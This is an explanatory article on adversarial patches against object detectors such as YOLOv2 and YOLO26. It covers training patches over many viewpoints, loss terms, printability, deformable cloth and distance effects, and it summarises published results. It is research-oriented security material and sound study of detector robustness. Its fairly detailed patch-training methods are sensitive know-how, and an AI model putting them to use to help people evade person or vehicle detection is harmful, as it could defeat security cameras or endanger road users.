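# Adversarial patches against object detectors when the camera moves: viewpoint, 3D objects and switching patches over time

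## Object detectors, adversarial patches and moving cameras

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "car" or "person" and a score. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and drones that follow a target use these lists. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern of limited size, printed or shown on a screen, that is optimised to make a detector miss an object or mislabel it. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made one about 40 centimetres square. A person detector can miss someone who holds this patch in front of their body.

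That demonstration used a fixed patch, whose content stays the same throughout the recording, and it worked best when the patch was held in the right place. But when the camera or the object moves, the viewpoint (the camera's distance and direction relative to the object) changes. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, therefore attached screens to a car and changed the pattern as the camera moved around it. This is a switched patch (many papers say "dynamic patch"), which shows one of several patterns computed in advance, depending on the viewpoint. How well either kind of patch keeps working as the viewpoint changes depends a good deal on how the detector turns pixels into boxes.

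### One image through YOLOv2

YOLO, short for "you only look once", is a family of detectors that process the whole image in a single pass. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) presented the second version, YOLOv2. It is an old model now, but both of the experiments above attacked it, and its output is easy to describe.

YOLOv2 shrinks a 416 by 416 pixel image by a factor of 32, which leaves a grid of 13 by 13 cells. In the original YOLO design, described in *You Only Look Once* (2015), the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each YOLOv2 cell outputs five candidate boxes, so an image of this size always yields 845 boxes, whatever it shows.

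Each candidate is a row of numbers. Four give the position and size of the box, and the fifth is the objectness score, the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. Redmon and Farhadi trained this score to predict how well the candidate overlaps a real object (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together), so a badly placed box should score low even when it contains something. The remaining numbers are class probabilities, one per label, each conditional on an object being there. A model trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled types of object, produces 85 numbers per candidate and nearly 72,000 for the whole picture.

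Two filters reduce these candidates to a short list. The first is the detection threshold, which discards every candidate that scores below a fixed value. Hoory and colleagues set a threshold of 0.5 on the objectness score. Some implementations apply the threshold to objectness multiplied by class probability. The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

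Suppose three candidates lie on the car, with objectness scores of 0.86, 0.71 and 0.58, and the other 842 score below the threshold of 0.5. Those three pass the threshold, NMS removes two as duplicates, and the detector outputs one box labelled "car". A patch then lowers the three scores to 0.44, 0.52 and 0.31. The candidate that scored highest now falls below the threshold, but the second still passes, so the detector still outputs a box for the car. To make the car vanish, the patch has to push every candidate on it below the threshold, though a score of 0.49 is low enough.

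If the detector applies its threshold to the product of the two scores, lowering the class probability can also remove the box. A candidate with an objectness of 0.86 and a "car" probability of 0.92 has a product of 0.79. If the "car" probability drops to 0.4 and no other label's probability rises to make up the difference, the product falls to 0.34 and the box disappears, even though the objectness score is unchanged.

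### Detectors without an objectness score

Some newer detectors have no objectness score, and some don't need NMS. Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO26, says in its glossary entry *Detection Head* that YOLOv1 through YOLOv5 use objectness. In *YOLOv3 and YOLOv3u*, it describes the output layers of YOLOv8 as "objectness-free". YOLO26, its current release, produces 8,400 candidates for an image of 640 by 640 pixels, each with four box values and one score per class, and the threshold applies to the class scores. According to Ultralytics' documentation, YOLO26 runs NMS by default, but users can choose a second set of output layers that was trained to give one prediction per object and doesn't need NMS. Transformer detectors did without NMS earlier. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced the first of them, DETR, which predicts a set of boxes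 at once and labels the superfluous ones "no object". Such models used to be slow, but in *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) present a real-time version that passes 60 on COCO's 100-point accuracy scale, the first real-time detector to do so as far as they know.

YOLO26 and DETR have no objectness score, which is what a patch against YOLOv2 may be optimised to lower. Such a patch may still work on them if the features it disturbs also feed the class scores, but it was not optimised to change those scores. A result on YOLOv2 is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 detector.

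### Adversarial examples, patches and physical attacks

The patch descends from the adversarial example, an image with a small, carefully computed disturbance that people do not notice and that makes a network give a wrong output. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, write it as a search for a disturbance $\delta$ to an image $x$ such that

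$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the network and $\epsilon$ is a cap on the size of the disturbance. In the commonest versions $\delta$ may touch every pixel, but only slightly. A patch reverses the bargain. It may change its own pixels as much as it likes and has to leave all the others alone, so anyone can see it, and it is something a person can print and carry.

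The patch does not have to lie on the object. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can sit anywhere in the image and makes the detector miss every object in it. A patch can affect detections elsewhere in the image because the network computes the values of a grid cell from a much wider area than the cell itself.

A digital attack edits the image file. A physical attack changes the scene before the camera records it, so the printer can shift the patch's colours, the camera can add noise, a shadow can fall across the pattern, or someone can tilt it. Many experiments fall between the two because researchers digitally paste the patch into recorded photographs. Thys and colleagues did this with photographs of pedestrians, and with their best patch YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people it had found before. For the printed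 patch, they provide video footage and say it seems to work quite well, but give no comparable percentage. Readers often mistake digital results like the 26% for physical ones.

Both experiments were white-box attacks, in which the attacker had full access to the target model, including its weights, and could calculate how to change each pixel of the patch to lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the model and see its output, or must hope for transfer. Transfer means that a patch succeeds against a detector, object or setting that was not used to train it. Success varies a lot depending on which of these changes. Hoory and colleagues reached success rates of up to 71% when they moved patches from one car model to another, while Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes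 regions and then classifies them.

### No box, wrong label, false object

A successful patch can produce different results, and some matter much more than others.

The detector may return no box for the object. Hoory and colleagues got this result in a test with pasted-in patches optimised to lower the objectness score. The scores fell across the whole grid, and the detector returned no boxes at all.

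A detector attacked with a patch may return a box in the right place with the wrong label. In one test, patches optimised against the "car" probability left the objectness scores mostly intact, and YOLOv2 drew a box around the car but labelled it "person".

The detector may instead return a false object, a box for something that is not in the scene. Thys and colleagues found this by accident when one of their patches, optimised against both scores for "person", came to resemble a teddy bear and the detector reported it as one.

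How much harm a wrong label does depends on how the system uses it. An alarm that reacts only to people stays silent if the detector labels an intruder "teddy bear", just as it would if the detector had missed the intruder. But a car that brakes for any vehicle ahead still brakes if the detector labels a car "truck", so the attack has almost no effect. The outcomes can also occur together in one frame, and the labels alone do not always distinguish them. If the output for a patched car is "cake", one has to check the position of the box to tell whether the detector mislabelled the car or missed it and found a cake in the patch.

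### Counting successful frames

The usual measure for video is the attack success rate, the share of test frames in which the attack has its intended effect. Hoory and colleagues count a frame as a success if the detector does not report the car as a car:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{frames with no detection labelled "car"}}{\text{all test frames}} \times 100\%.$$

Under this definition, a frame counts as a success if the detector calls the car a truck. They noticed this problem because "bus" and "truck" kept appearing in their results, and they added a stricter count in which a frame succeeds only if the output contains no car, bus or truck. An invented ten-frame clip shows how much the two counts can differ.

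| Output for the car | Frames | Success if "car" is not reported | Success if no vehicle is reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "car" | 2 | no | no |
| "truck" | 4 | yes | no |
| "cake" | 1 | yes | yes |
| no box | 3 | yes | yes |
| **Success rate** | **10** | **80%** | **40%** |

In this example, the same clip and patch give 80% on the lenient count and 40% on the strict one. The figures were closer in the real experiment, where the best results over a quarter-circle around the car were 80% and 72%. These two results come from different patches, and Hoory and colleagues optimised the ones behind the 72% against all three vehicle labels. The gap therefore doesn't show that the detector labelled the car a "bus" or "truck" in 8% of frames.

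A success rate also depends on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 removes more boxes, with or without a patch. The formula also counts frames where the detector would have failed without a patch, so it needs a control. Thys and colleagues ran one by pasting in a patch of unoptimised random noise, which cut the share of people found from 100% to 87%. Part of any patch's effect comes from covering some of the object.

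### When the camera or the object moves

The camera can move while the object stands still, as when a drone circles a parked car. The object can move while the camera stands still, as when a truck passes a speed camera, or both can move, as with two cars on the same road. Hoory and colleagues discuss all three cases and tested the first by carrying a phone around a parked car in an underground garage, recording it from different directions at a constant distance of four metres.

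The shape of the patch in the image depends only on the relative position of the camera and the object, so a camera that moves around a car can record the same series of views as a stationary camera filming a turning car. But the background slides past behind the object when the camera moves and stays still when only the object moves, although the light on the patch may then change from one metre to the next. When both move, the viewpoint may hardly change. A car following another at the same speed has nearly the same view of its rear for minutes, which makes this an easy case for a fixed patch, even at motorway speed.

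In the other cases a video is a series of different pictures, and rough geometry shows how much they differ. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view feeds YOLOv2's 416-pixel input. A patch 40 centimetres wide, seen square-on from four metres, is about 36 pixels across, slightly more than one grid cell. From 16 metres it is 9 pixels across. If the camera stays four metres away but moves 60 degrees to the side, the patch keeps its height but shrinks to 18 pixels in width. At 80 degrees it is about 6 pixels wide, and past 90 degrees a flat patch is out of sight. The view of the car also changes from rear to side. The car's centre may cross into another cell, and the patch then has to suppress other candidate boxes.

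YOLOv2 keeps nothing from one frame to the next. It computes 845 new candidates for every picture, and the patch has to succeed again each time. Somebody walking round a car at a normal pace and a distance of four metres covers a quarter-circle in about four and a half seconds. That is 90 frames at 20 frames per second, the rate at which Hoory and colleagues cut up their training video, so the view changes by only about one degree per frame. The results in neighbouring frames are therefore not independent, and a patch that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next few too. At a success rate of 80%, the detector might pick up the car for a single frame every now and then, or it might report the car without interruption for almost a second. The difference matters for a system that links detections over time into a track, its record of one object, but the success rate does not show it.

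## How a patch is trained to work across many views

A fixed patch keeps the same pattern when the camera moves, so that pattern has to lower the detector's scores from four metres and from twelve, in sun and in shade. Before the patch is used, researchers digitally paste it into many photographs under randomly chosen conditions and change its pixels until the scores drop on average. This method took shape between 2017 and 2019 and has changed less than one might expect. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attacked recent detectors using a loss that still took two of its three terms from Thys and colleagues.

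### One training step

Thys and colleagues first ran YOLOv2 on the Inria dataset, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and kept the boxes it drew around people. The training program uses these boxes to place the patch, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. People YOLOv2 misses are left out, so the detector finds 100% of the remaining people when there is no patch.

The patch starts out as random pixel values, and the detector's weights stay frozen throughout. Ordinary training changes the weights of a network to fit the pictures. Here the pictures change to suit the weights, and only inside the patch. One step runs as follows:

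1. The program draws a batch of photographs with people in them.
2. For each person it copies the patch and alters the copy at random, for example by turning it, resizing it, making it brighter or adding noise.
3. It maps the copy into the photograph at a set position relative to the person's box.
4. The detector processes the photographs and outputs its candidate boxes with their scores.
5. The program computes the loss, a single number that is high if the detector still finds the people.
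6. It works backwards through all these operations to find how the loss would change with each pixel of the patch, and moves each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The program then draws new photographs and new random changes and starts again. It can work backwards from the loss to the patch only if every operation between them is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a pixel leads to a small, calculable change in the result. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports that training a single higher-order patch, which is trained against detectors already hardened with earlier patches, takes about three and a half hours on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

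Thys and colleagues turned and resized the patch and pasted it over the middle of the person. But a camera that looks at a square from the side records a four-sided shape whose far edge is shorter than its near edge. A perspective mapping reproduces this. It takes a point $(u,v)$ on the patch to a point $(x,y)$ in the photograph:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \\ w \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (x,y)=\left(\frac{x'}{w},\frac{y'}{w}\right).$$

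The positions of the patch's four corners in the photograph determine the $3 \times 3$ matrix $H$. Dividing by $w$ shrinks the parts of the patch that are further away. Without that division, the mapping is affine, so it can turn, stretch and slant the patch but keeps parallel edges parallel.

The difference between an affine mapping and the full perspective mapping is small when the patch is far from the camera and large when it is close. For example, a 40-centimetre square patch might be turned 60 degrees away from a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a 416-pixel image. When the centre of the patch is four metres away, its near edge is about 38 pixels tall and its far edge about 35, so an affine mapping is nearly right. At one metre, the edges are about 174 and 123 pixels tall. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019)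 used the full perspective mapping, and marked four corner points on a shirt by hand to compute it.

### What the loss pushes down

The main term of the loss has to measure how well the detector still finds the person. Thys and colleagues tried three versions. If candidate box $i$ has objectness $o_i$ and a "person" probability of $c_i$, they are

$$L_{\text{cls}}=\max_i c_i, \qquad L_{\text{obj}}=\max_i o_i, \qquad L_{\text{obj-cls}}=\max_i \,(o_i\,c_i).$$

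Each takes the maximum candidate score because a person disappears from the output only when that score falls below the threshold. As a result, only one candidate per picture affects the update. If three boxes on a person score 0.86, 0.71 and 0.58, a training step lowers the 0.86, and it may take many steps before another box has the highest score and training starts to lower that one.

Suppose the leading candidate box has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8, which gives a product of 0.72. The detector discards boxes whose product is below 0.5. A patch can therefore get this box discarded by lowering either the objectness to 0.6 (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) or the "person" probability to 0.55 (0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495).

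Both changes remove the "person" box, but lowering the class probability is less reliable than lowering objectness. YOLOv2's class probabilities add up to one, so whatever "person" loses goes to other labels. If "person" drops to 0.3 and "teddy bear" rises to 0.6 while objectness stays at 0.9, the product for "teddy bear" is 0.54, which is above the 0.5 threshold, and the detector outputs a box with that label. Neither change is enough against a detector that applies the threshold to objectness alone, because objectness is still 0.6 after the first change and 0.9 after the second.

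The product loss may favour lowering the class score over lowering objectness. YOLOv2 computes both scores by squeezing raw outputs into the range from 0 to 1, so a score near either end changes little when its raw output changes. In this example, the product changes at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 with the raw objectness output and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144 with the raw "person" output. All else being equal, the pull on the class score is twice as strong. This might partly explain why one of the patches trained with the product loss came to resemble a teddy bear, although a calculation for a single box can't settle that.

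The objectness patch was clearly the most effective of the three. YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people with this patch, 39% with the product patch and 78% with the class patch. The class patch result was less than ten percentage points below the figure for random noise.

Detectors without an objectness score need a different target, so Liang and colleagues used the highest "person" confidence among all the candidates. They trained a separate patch for each detector on 1,324 photographs with one person each and tested it on 331 others. Each patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. To separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering part of the body, they first pasted in a plain grey square of the same size and kept only the photographs in which the detector still found the person. An attack succeeded if, with the patch applied, no detected box overlapped the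 person's true box by at least half (shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover).

By this measure, the patches succeeded in 78% of the remaining photographs against YOLO11s, 65% against YOLO26s and 62% against RT-DETRv2, a transformer detector. So the old training method also works against recent detectors once the loss uses the right score. All of these patches were digital, so the figures don't show how many would still work when printed.

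### Smooth patterns and printable colours

If the loss contains only the detection score, training can produce patterns that no printer or camera reproduces properly. Thys and colleagues therefore added two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the additions count. $L_{\text{tv}}$ is the total variation, which compares every pixel $p$ of the patch $P$ with its neighbour below, $p_{\downarrow}$, and its neighbour to the right, $p_{\rightarrow}$:

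$$L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{(p-p_{\downarrow})^2+(p-p_{\rightarrow})^2}.$$

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel that differs from these neighbours by 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5 to the sum. In a chequerboard of single black and white pixels, each pixel adds about 1.4, the highest possible value. In a smooth transition from black to white over 300 pixels, each adds about 0.003. Minimising the sum therefore favours soft transitions, which are useful, according to Wang and colleagues, because cameras are unlikely to record extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately.

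$L_{\text{nps}}$ is the non-printability score. It compares every pixel of the patch $P$ with a list $C$ of colours that a common printer can produce, and adds up the distances to the nearest one:

$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p\in P}\ \min_{c\in C}|p-c|.$$

A colour on the list of printable colours adds nothing to the loss, while a bright green that would print duller increases it. Xu and colleagues found it hard to choose a good weight for this loss term, which also made optimisation difficult because it isn't smooth. Instead, they printed a palette, compared 960 colour samples with the digital originals, and fitted a formula that predicts how each colour will print. They apply this formula to the pattern during training, so the detector always receives the predicted printed colours.

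Patches can lose much of their effect when they are printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) trained patches for five objects with two published attack methods. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch. It fell to 0.66 with patches pasted in digitally, but only to 0.90 with printed ones, despite the use of an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. They also report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but this figure counts even the slightest change, and 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The difference in confidence between 0.66 and 0.90 is a better measure of the lost effect, though it includes camera noise as well as the printer's errors.

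A patch shown on a screen is not printed, so its training does not need the term that keeps colours printable. Hoory and colleagues left this term out for their screens on a car, as did Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. The camera still alters a screen's colours, so other parts of the training have to allow for that.

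Dropping the term doesn't necessarily make a patch stronger, either. Bagley and colleagues left it out of the 2019 recipe, and the resulting patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 45, compared with 25 for the original patch. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The result is odd because removing a restriction should make a low detection score easier to reach. But they compared only one patch of each kind, so the difference may come from the particular training runs.

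### Averaging over sampled views

The random changes in each training step are the part of the method that prepares a patch for a moving camera. They come from expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. For a patch $p$ it amounts to

$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(\text{apply}(p,x,t))\big)\Big].$$

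Here $x$ is a photograph and $t$ is one combination of angle, size, light and noise, drawn at random from a chosen range $T$. The function "apply" alters the patch according to $t$ and places it in the photograph, $f$ is the detector, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all combinations in $T$. With many photographs, the average covers those too. The program cannot compute this average exactly because there are infinitely many combinations, so at every step it estimates the average from a few newly drawn ones.

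A patch with a lower average loss across views can still hide the person in fewer of them. Consider an invented example with two views and a detection threshold of 0.5. With patch A, the person scores 0.10 from the front and 0.85 from a slightly different angle, an average of 0.475. With patch B, the person scores 0.45 in both views, so B has a lower average than A and also hides the person in both views. With patch C, the scores are 0.02 and 0.70, an average of 0.36. Training to minimize the average would therefore favor C over B, even though the detector still finds the person in one of the two views.

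In early experiments, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs so that a classifier would assign each one a wrong label chosen at random, and on average it did so in 96% of the sampled views. They then put a 3D model inside the "apply" function and printed two objects, varying the strength of red, green and blue at random during training to allow for the printer's colour errors. In 100 photographs of a plastic turtle taken from many sides, the classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 and a kind of turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. These attacks only had to change a single label for the whole picture, whereas a patch against a detector has to suppress every candidate box on the object.

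The changes a patch can withstand depend on which transformations $T$ includes. The table lists common choices from the survey by Wang and colleagues next to the ranges that Athalye and colleagues used for flat images. Brightness and noise values are relative to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Random change | What it stands for | Wang and colleagues | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | a tilted camera or patch | ±15° | ±22.5° |
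| Scale | distance | 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Affine distortion | a slanted view or a bent patch | standard deviation 0.1 | none |
| Brightness | light | ±0.25 | ±0.05 |
| Contrast | camera settings | 0.5 to 1.5 | none |
| Shift | an inexact position | ±0.04 | anywhere in the image |
| Noise | camera noise | ±0.15 | standard deviation up to 0.1 |

Thys and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both trained with rotations of up to 20 degrees. These rotations turn the patch within the image, as when someone holds it crooked. They don't include views from 20 degrees to the side, which change the patch differently. For example, a patch on a car door looks narrower as the viewer walks around the car.

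A patch may fail under real conditions that were never part of $T$, for which Athalye and colleagues say there is no guarantee. Thys and colleagues noticed that the detector found people again when their patch was off-centre, and in training it had always been in the centre. The brightness change in the table makes the whole patch lighter or darker, so it doesn't prepare a patch for a shadow edge running across it. But Bagley and colleagues varied only rotation, size, brightness, contrast and noise, not viewing angle, and their patches still had some effect from 45 degrees to the side.

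Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider $T$ generally requires a larger change to the image. A patch has only so many pixels, and none can be darker than black or brighter than white, so at some point improving the patch for one view must make it less effective from another.

Random variation in training seems to help when it resembles what the camera will record, and otherwise it can do harm. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), Cheng, Hu and colleagues trained three patches with the method of Xu and colleagues, varying colour and noise by the usual amount, three times as much and ten times as much. The printed patches had average success rates of 22%, 10% and 8% respectively over distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found no benefit from adding simulated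 weather when training patches against detectors of vehicles in aerial images, and the addition may have weakened the patches.

### Patches on cloth

All the mappings so far treat the patch as a flat, stiff sheet. But a pattern on a T-shirt folds and stretches as the wearer walks, and different parts move in different directions.

Xu and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how a shirt moves. They printed a chequerboard on one and filmed people wearing it, which gave them 40 short clips with about 2,000 frames. Software located up to 128 corners of the chequerboard in each frame. After lining up two frames with a perspective mapping, they paired each corner with the nearest one in the other frame, and so knew how far the cloth had shifted at each of these points. A thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending, fills in the rest. The horizontal shift of a point $\mathbf p=(\phi,\psi)$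 is

$$\Delta(\mathbf p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U\big(\lVert\hat{\mathbf p}_i-\mathbf p\rVert\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r,$$

and the vertical shift has the same form. The first three terms move, stretch and slant the whole shirt evenly, and the sum adds local bending around the $n$ paired corners $\hat{\mathbf p}_i$. The coefficients $a$ and $c$ follow from a set of linear equations. During training, the program bends the adversarial pattern in these recorded ways before it adds the usual changes of size, light and so on.

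They then printed the pattern on a shirt and filmed 24 new videos of two or three people walking, one of them wearing it. A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes. For comparison, they also trained a pattern without the cloth model and made a patch of the same size by running the code of Thys and colleagues on their own data.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, printed |
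|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, no cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The second and third rows differ only in the cloth model, so it adds about 20 percentage points to the success rate on a printed shirt. The gap between the first and second rows is harder to interpret because several things changed at once, including the treatment of colour. The detection threshold was 0.7, so a wearer with a score of 0.65 counts as hidden. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, the success rates would probably be lower.

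The success rate also varied widely around the 57% average. Against YOLOv2, the shirt reached 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. In separate tests of posture, it reached 63% when the wearer ran on the spot but only 32% when they sat down, which hides part of the pattern. It worked well up to about 20 degrees to the side and four metres away. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply, and beyond seven metres the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly.

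Clothing is still a difficult case. *VFACamou* (2026) says that most existing physical attacks are designed for rigid or slightly deformable objects and are poorly suited to people, whose poses and clothes vary widely. *AdvReal* (2025) trains patches on flat images and 3D models at the same time to cover more of this variation.

### Scale and distance

Most training programs simulate distance by shrinking the patch. Cheng and colleagues showed that this doesn't accurately reproduce how a distant patch looks on camera, because resizing leaves out the effects of the air and the camera. Air scatters some of the light from a distant object and adds light from the sky, so the object's colours shift towards the sky's. The camera's filter and sensor blur fine detail, and its software then sharpens the image and adjusts the colours.

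They built a converter that applies these effects one after another. Its first stage, for an object at distance $d$, is

$$I_d = I_0\,e^{-\beta d}+S\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big),$$

where $I_0$ is the image from close up, $S$ is the colour of the sky and $\beta$ is larger when the air is hazier. The whole converter has only 15 adjustable numbers. To set them, Cheng and colleagues printed 45 pictures and photographed them from seven distances between 4 and 40 metres on five days. On nine other pictures, the converter's error stayed at about 0.11 at all distances, while the error from plain shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16.

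More realistic distant images also showed that an update that improves the patch at one distance can spoil it at another. From far away the camera records only the patch's coarse shapes, and the shapes that work at 40 metres are different from those that work at 4. Cheng and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first uses mostly distant views to settle the coarse shapes. The second uses mostly close views and adds a loss term that preserves these shapes, so that training changes mainly the fine texture. The team also used smaller cut-outs of the patch for close views, which makes it harder for these views to alter the overall pattern.

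The test used patches of 72 by 50 centimetres against YOLOv5, with three people in three places at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. An attack succeeded if the detector output no correct box with a confidence above 0.5. Without either improvement, the average success rate was 22%. The converter raised it to 65%, and separating coarse and fine patterns raised it to 74%. Most of the gain came from showing the detector more realistic pictures during training. The patch averaged 76% at eight other distances between and around the original ones, so its success wasn't limited to the seven distances in the main test.

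Bagley and colleagues instead changed the patch so that blurring would destroy less of it. Resizing mixes the colours of neighbouring pixels. For example, halving the size of a fine black-and-white chequerboard by averaging leaves an even grey. Large areas of a single colour survive much better. Total variation helps a little, but it produces soft gradients, whereas Bagley and colleagues wanted flat areas with hard edges, known as superpixels.

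A standard algorithm called SLIC creates them. It describes each pixel by its position and colour, and its distance from the centre of a cluster is

$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2},$$

where $D_s$ is the distance in position, $D_c$ the difference in colour, and $\omega$ sets how much position counts. Each pixel joins a nearby cluster and takes on the cluster's average colour. Doing this to a finished patch doesn't help: YOLOv2's average precision was 31 with a patch clustered after training, against 25 with the ordinary patch of Thys and colleagues.

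So they put the clustering inside the training step. Assigning pixels to clusters is not differentiable, because a pixel either belongs to a cluster or doesn't, so they treated the membership as constant for the length of one step. Every pixel in a cluster then receives the average change for that cluster. For example, if training would otherwise change the four pixels in a cluster by 4, 0, 2 and −2, it changes all four by 1. At the next step SLIC forms the clusters again from the new colours, so their edges can move during training.

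In the digital test, two patches made in this way lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 22 and 16, compared with 25 for the ordinary patch, so only the second was clearly better. Both came from a series of trials with 500 to 4,000 clusters, in which patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters worked poorly. Some of their advantage may come from being chosen from many attempts.

Bagley and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled physical test. They put a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities, so they could swap patches without moving anything else. They filmed from two to nine metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, and compared the detector's average objectness scores, using a black screen and random noise as controls. The new patches lowered the scores more than the ordinary patch at most distances and angles. All the patches generally got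 weaker with distance, but the results jumped erratically from one distance to the next. When real people held the patches and moved about, both kinds hid them only some of the time, and failed in most of the tests where the patch was shifted or turned.

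## How viewpoint and placement limit a fixed patch

Training on many views can help a fixed patch work at different distances and slants, but only if the camera records enough of the pattern. How much it records depends on the viewpoint and on whether the patch is on the object, beside it, in the background or on the camera's lens.

### The size of a patch in the image

In a pinhole camera, the simplest model of a camera, light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole and lands on a sensor behind it. The triangle between the hole and the patch has the same shape as the smaller one between the hole and the patch's image. A patch of width $w$ at distance $d$, turned away from the camera by an angle $\theta$, therefore has

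$$\text{width in the image}\approx\frac{f\,w\cos\theta}{d},$$

where $f$ is the distance from the hole to the sensor, counted in pixels. The term $\cos\theta$ describes foreshortening, the narrowing of a surface that faces away from the viewer. For a patch 0.7 metres wide, about the size of a stop sign, and a camera with $f$ = 1,000 pixels, the formula gives these widths:

| Distance | Seen square-on | Turned by 60° |
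|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 175 pixels | 88 pixels |
| 20 m | 35 pixels | 18 pixels |

A square patch loses 96% of its pixels when its distance from the camera grows from 4 to 20 metres, but half when it turns 60 degrees, because distance reduces its height as well as its width. The detector then shrinks the image. If the camera's frame is 1,920 pixels wide and the network's input is 416, the 35 pixels become fewer than 8.

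As the camera moves away, the patch and the object shrink together in the image, so the patch covers the same share of the object. That share also stays the same when a flat sign turns. But as the camera moves from behind a car towards its side, more of the side comes into view. From far away, a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long appears about $1.8\cos\theta+4.5\sin\theta$ metres wide, where $\theta$ is the angle from directly behind. A 0.7-metre patch on the rear takes up 39% of that width from directly behind, 16% at 30 degrees and 7% at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees the patch's apparent width has only halved, and the rest of the loss comes from the unpatched side of the car.

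As the camera moves further round, the car hides its own patch (self-occlusion). If a camera circles the centre of this car, starting four metres behind the bumper, the rear goes out of view after 69 degrees in either direction, so it is visible for only 38% of the full circle. No choice of pixels can help in the remaining 62%. Including those views in training adds a loss that is the same for every pattern, so they don't help improve the patch.

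The usual training method pastes the patch into a two-dimensional picture as if the object were flat. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a patch works only in a specific view. An obvious answer is to put patches on more sides of the object, and Hoory and colleagues also tested a car with two screens.

### Can one pattern work from most viewpoints?

In 2017 it was an open question whether a printed pattern could fool a detector from more than a narrow range of viewpoints. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the patterns of the time could not. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 photographs to the sign, and used three standard methods to alter the images so that YOLO missed it. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because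 the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances represented several metres on the road.

| Printed sign | YOLO found it at 0.5 m | YOLO found it at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in 20 small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered with L-BFGS, a line-search method | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, two of the three methods roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, all three were ineffective. The result at 1.5 metres is weaker evidence because YOLO detected only 28% of the clean signs at that distance, but a working attack should still have lowered that rate.

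A pattern can also work better from farther away, though. Lu and colleagues printed 30 signs with coarser disturbances, computed against a traffic sign classifier. With one of the methods, YOLO detected 47% of these signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% of the clean signs. At 1.5 metres it detected only 7%, compared with 30% of the clean signs. The 7% is only two signs, so the figure is imprecise, but the result fits their view that each pattern works best at a particular distance and gets worse on either side of it.

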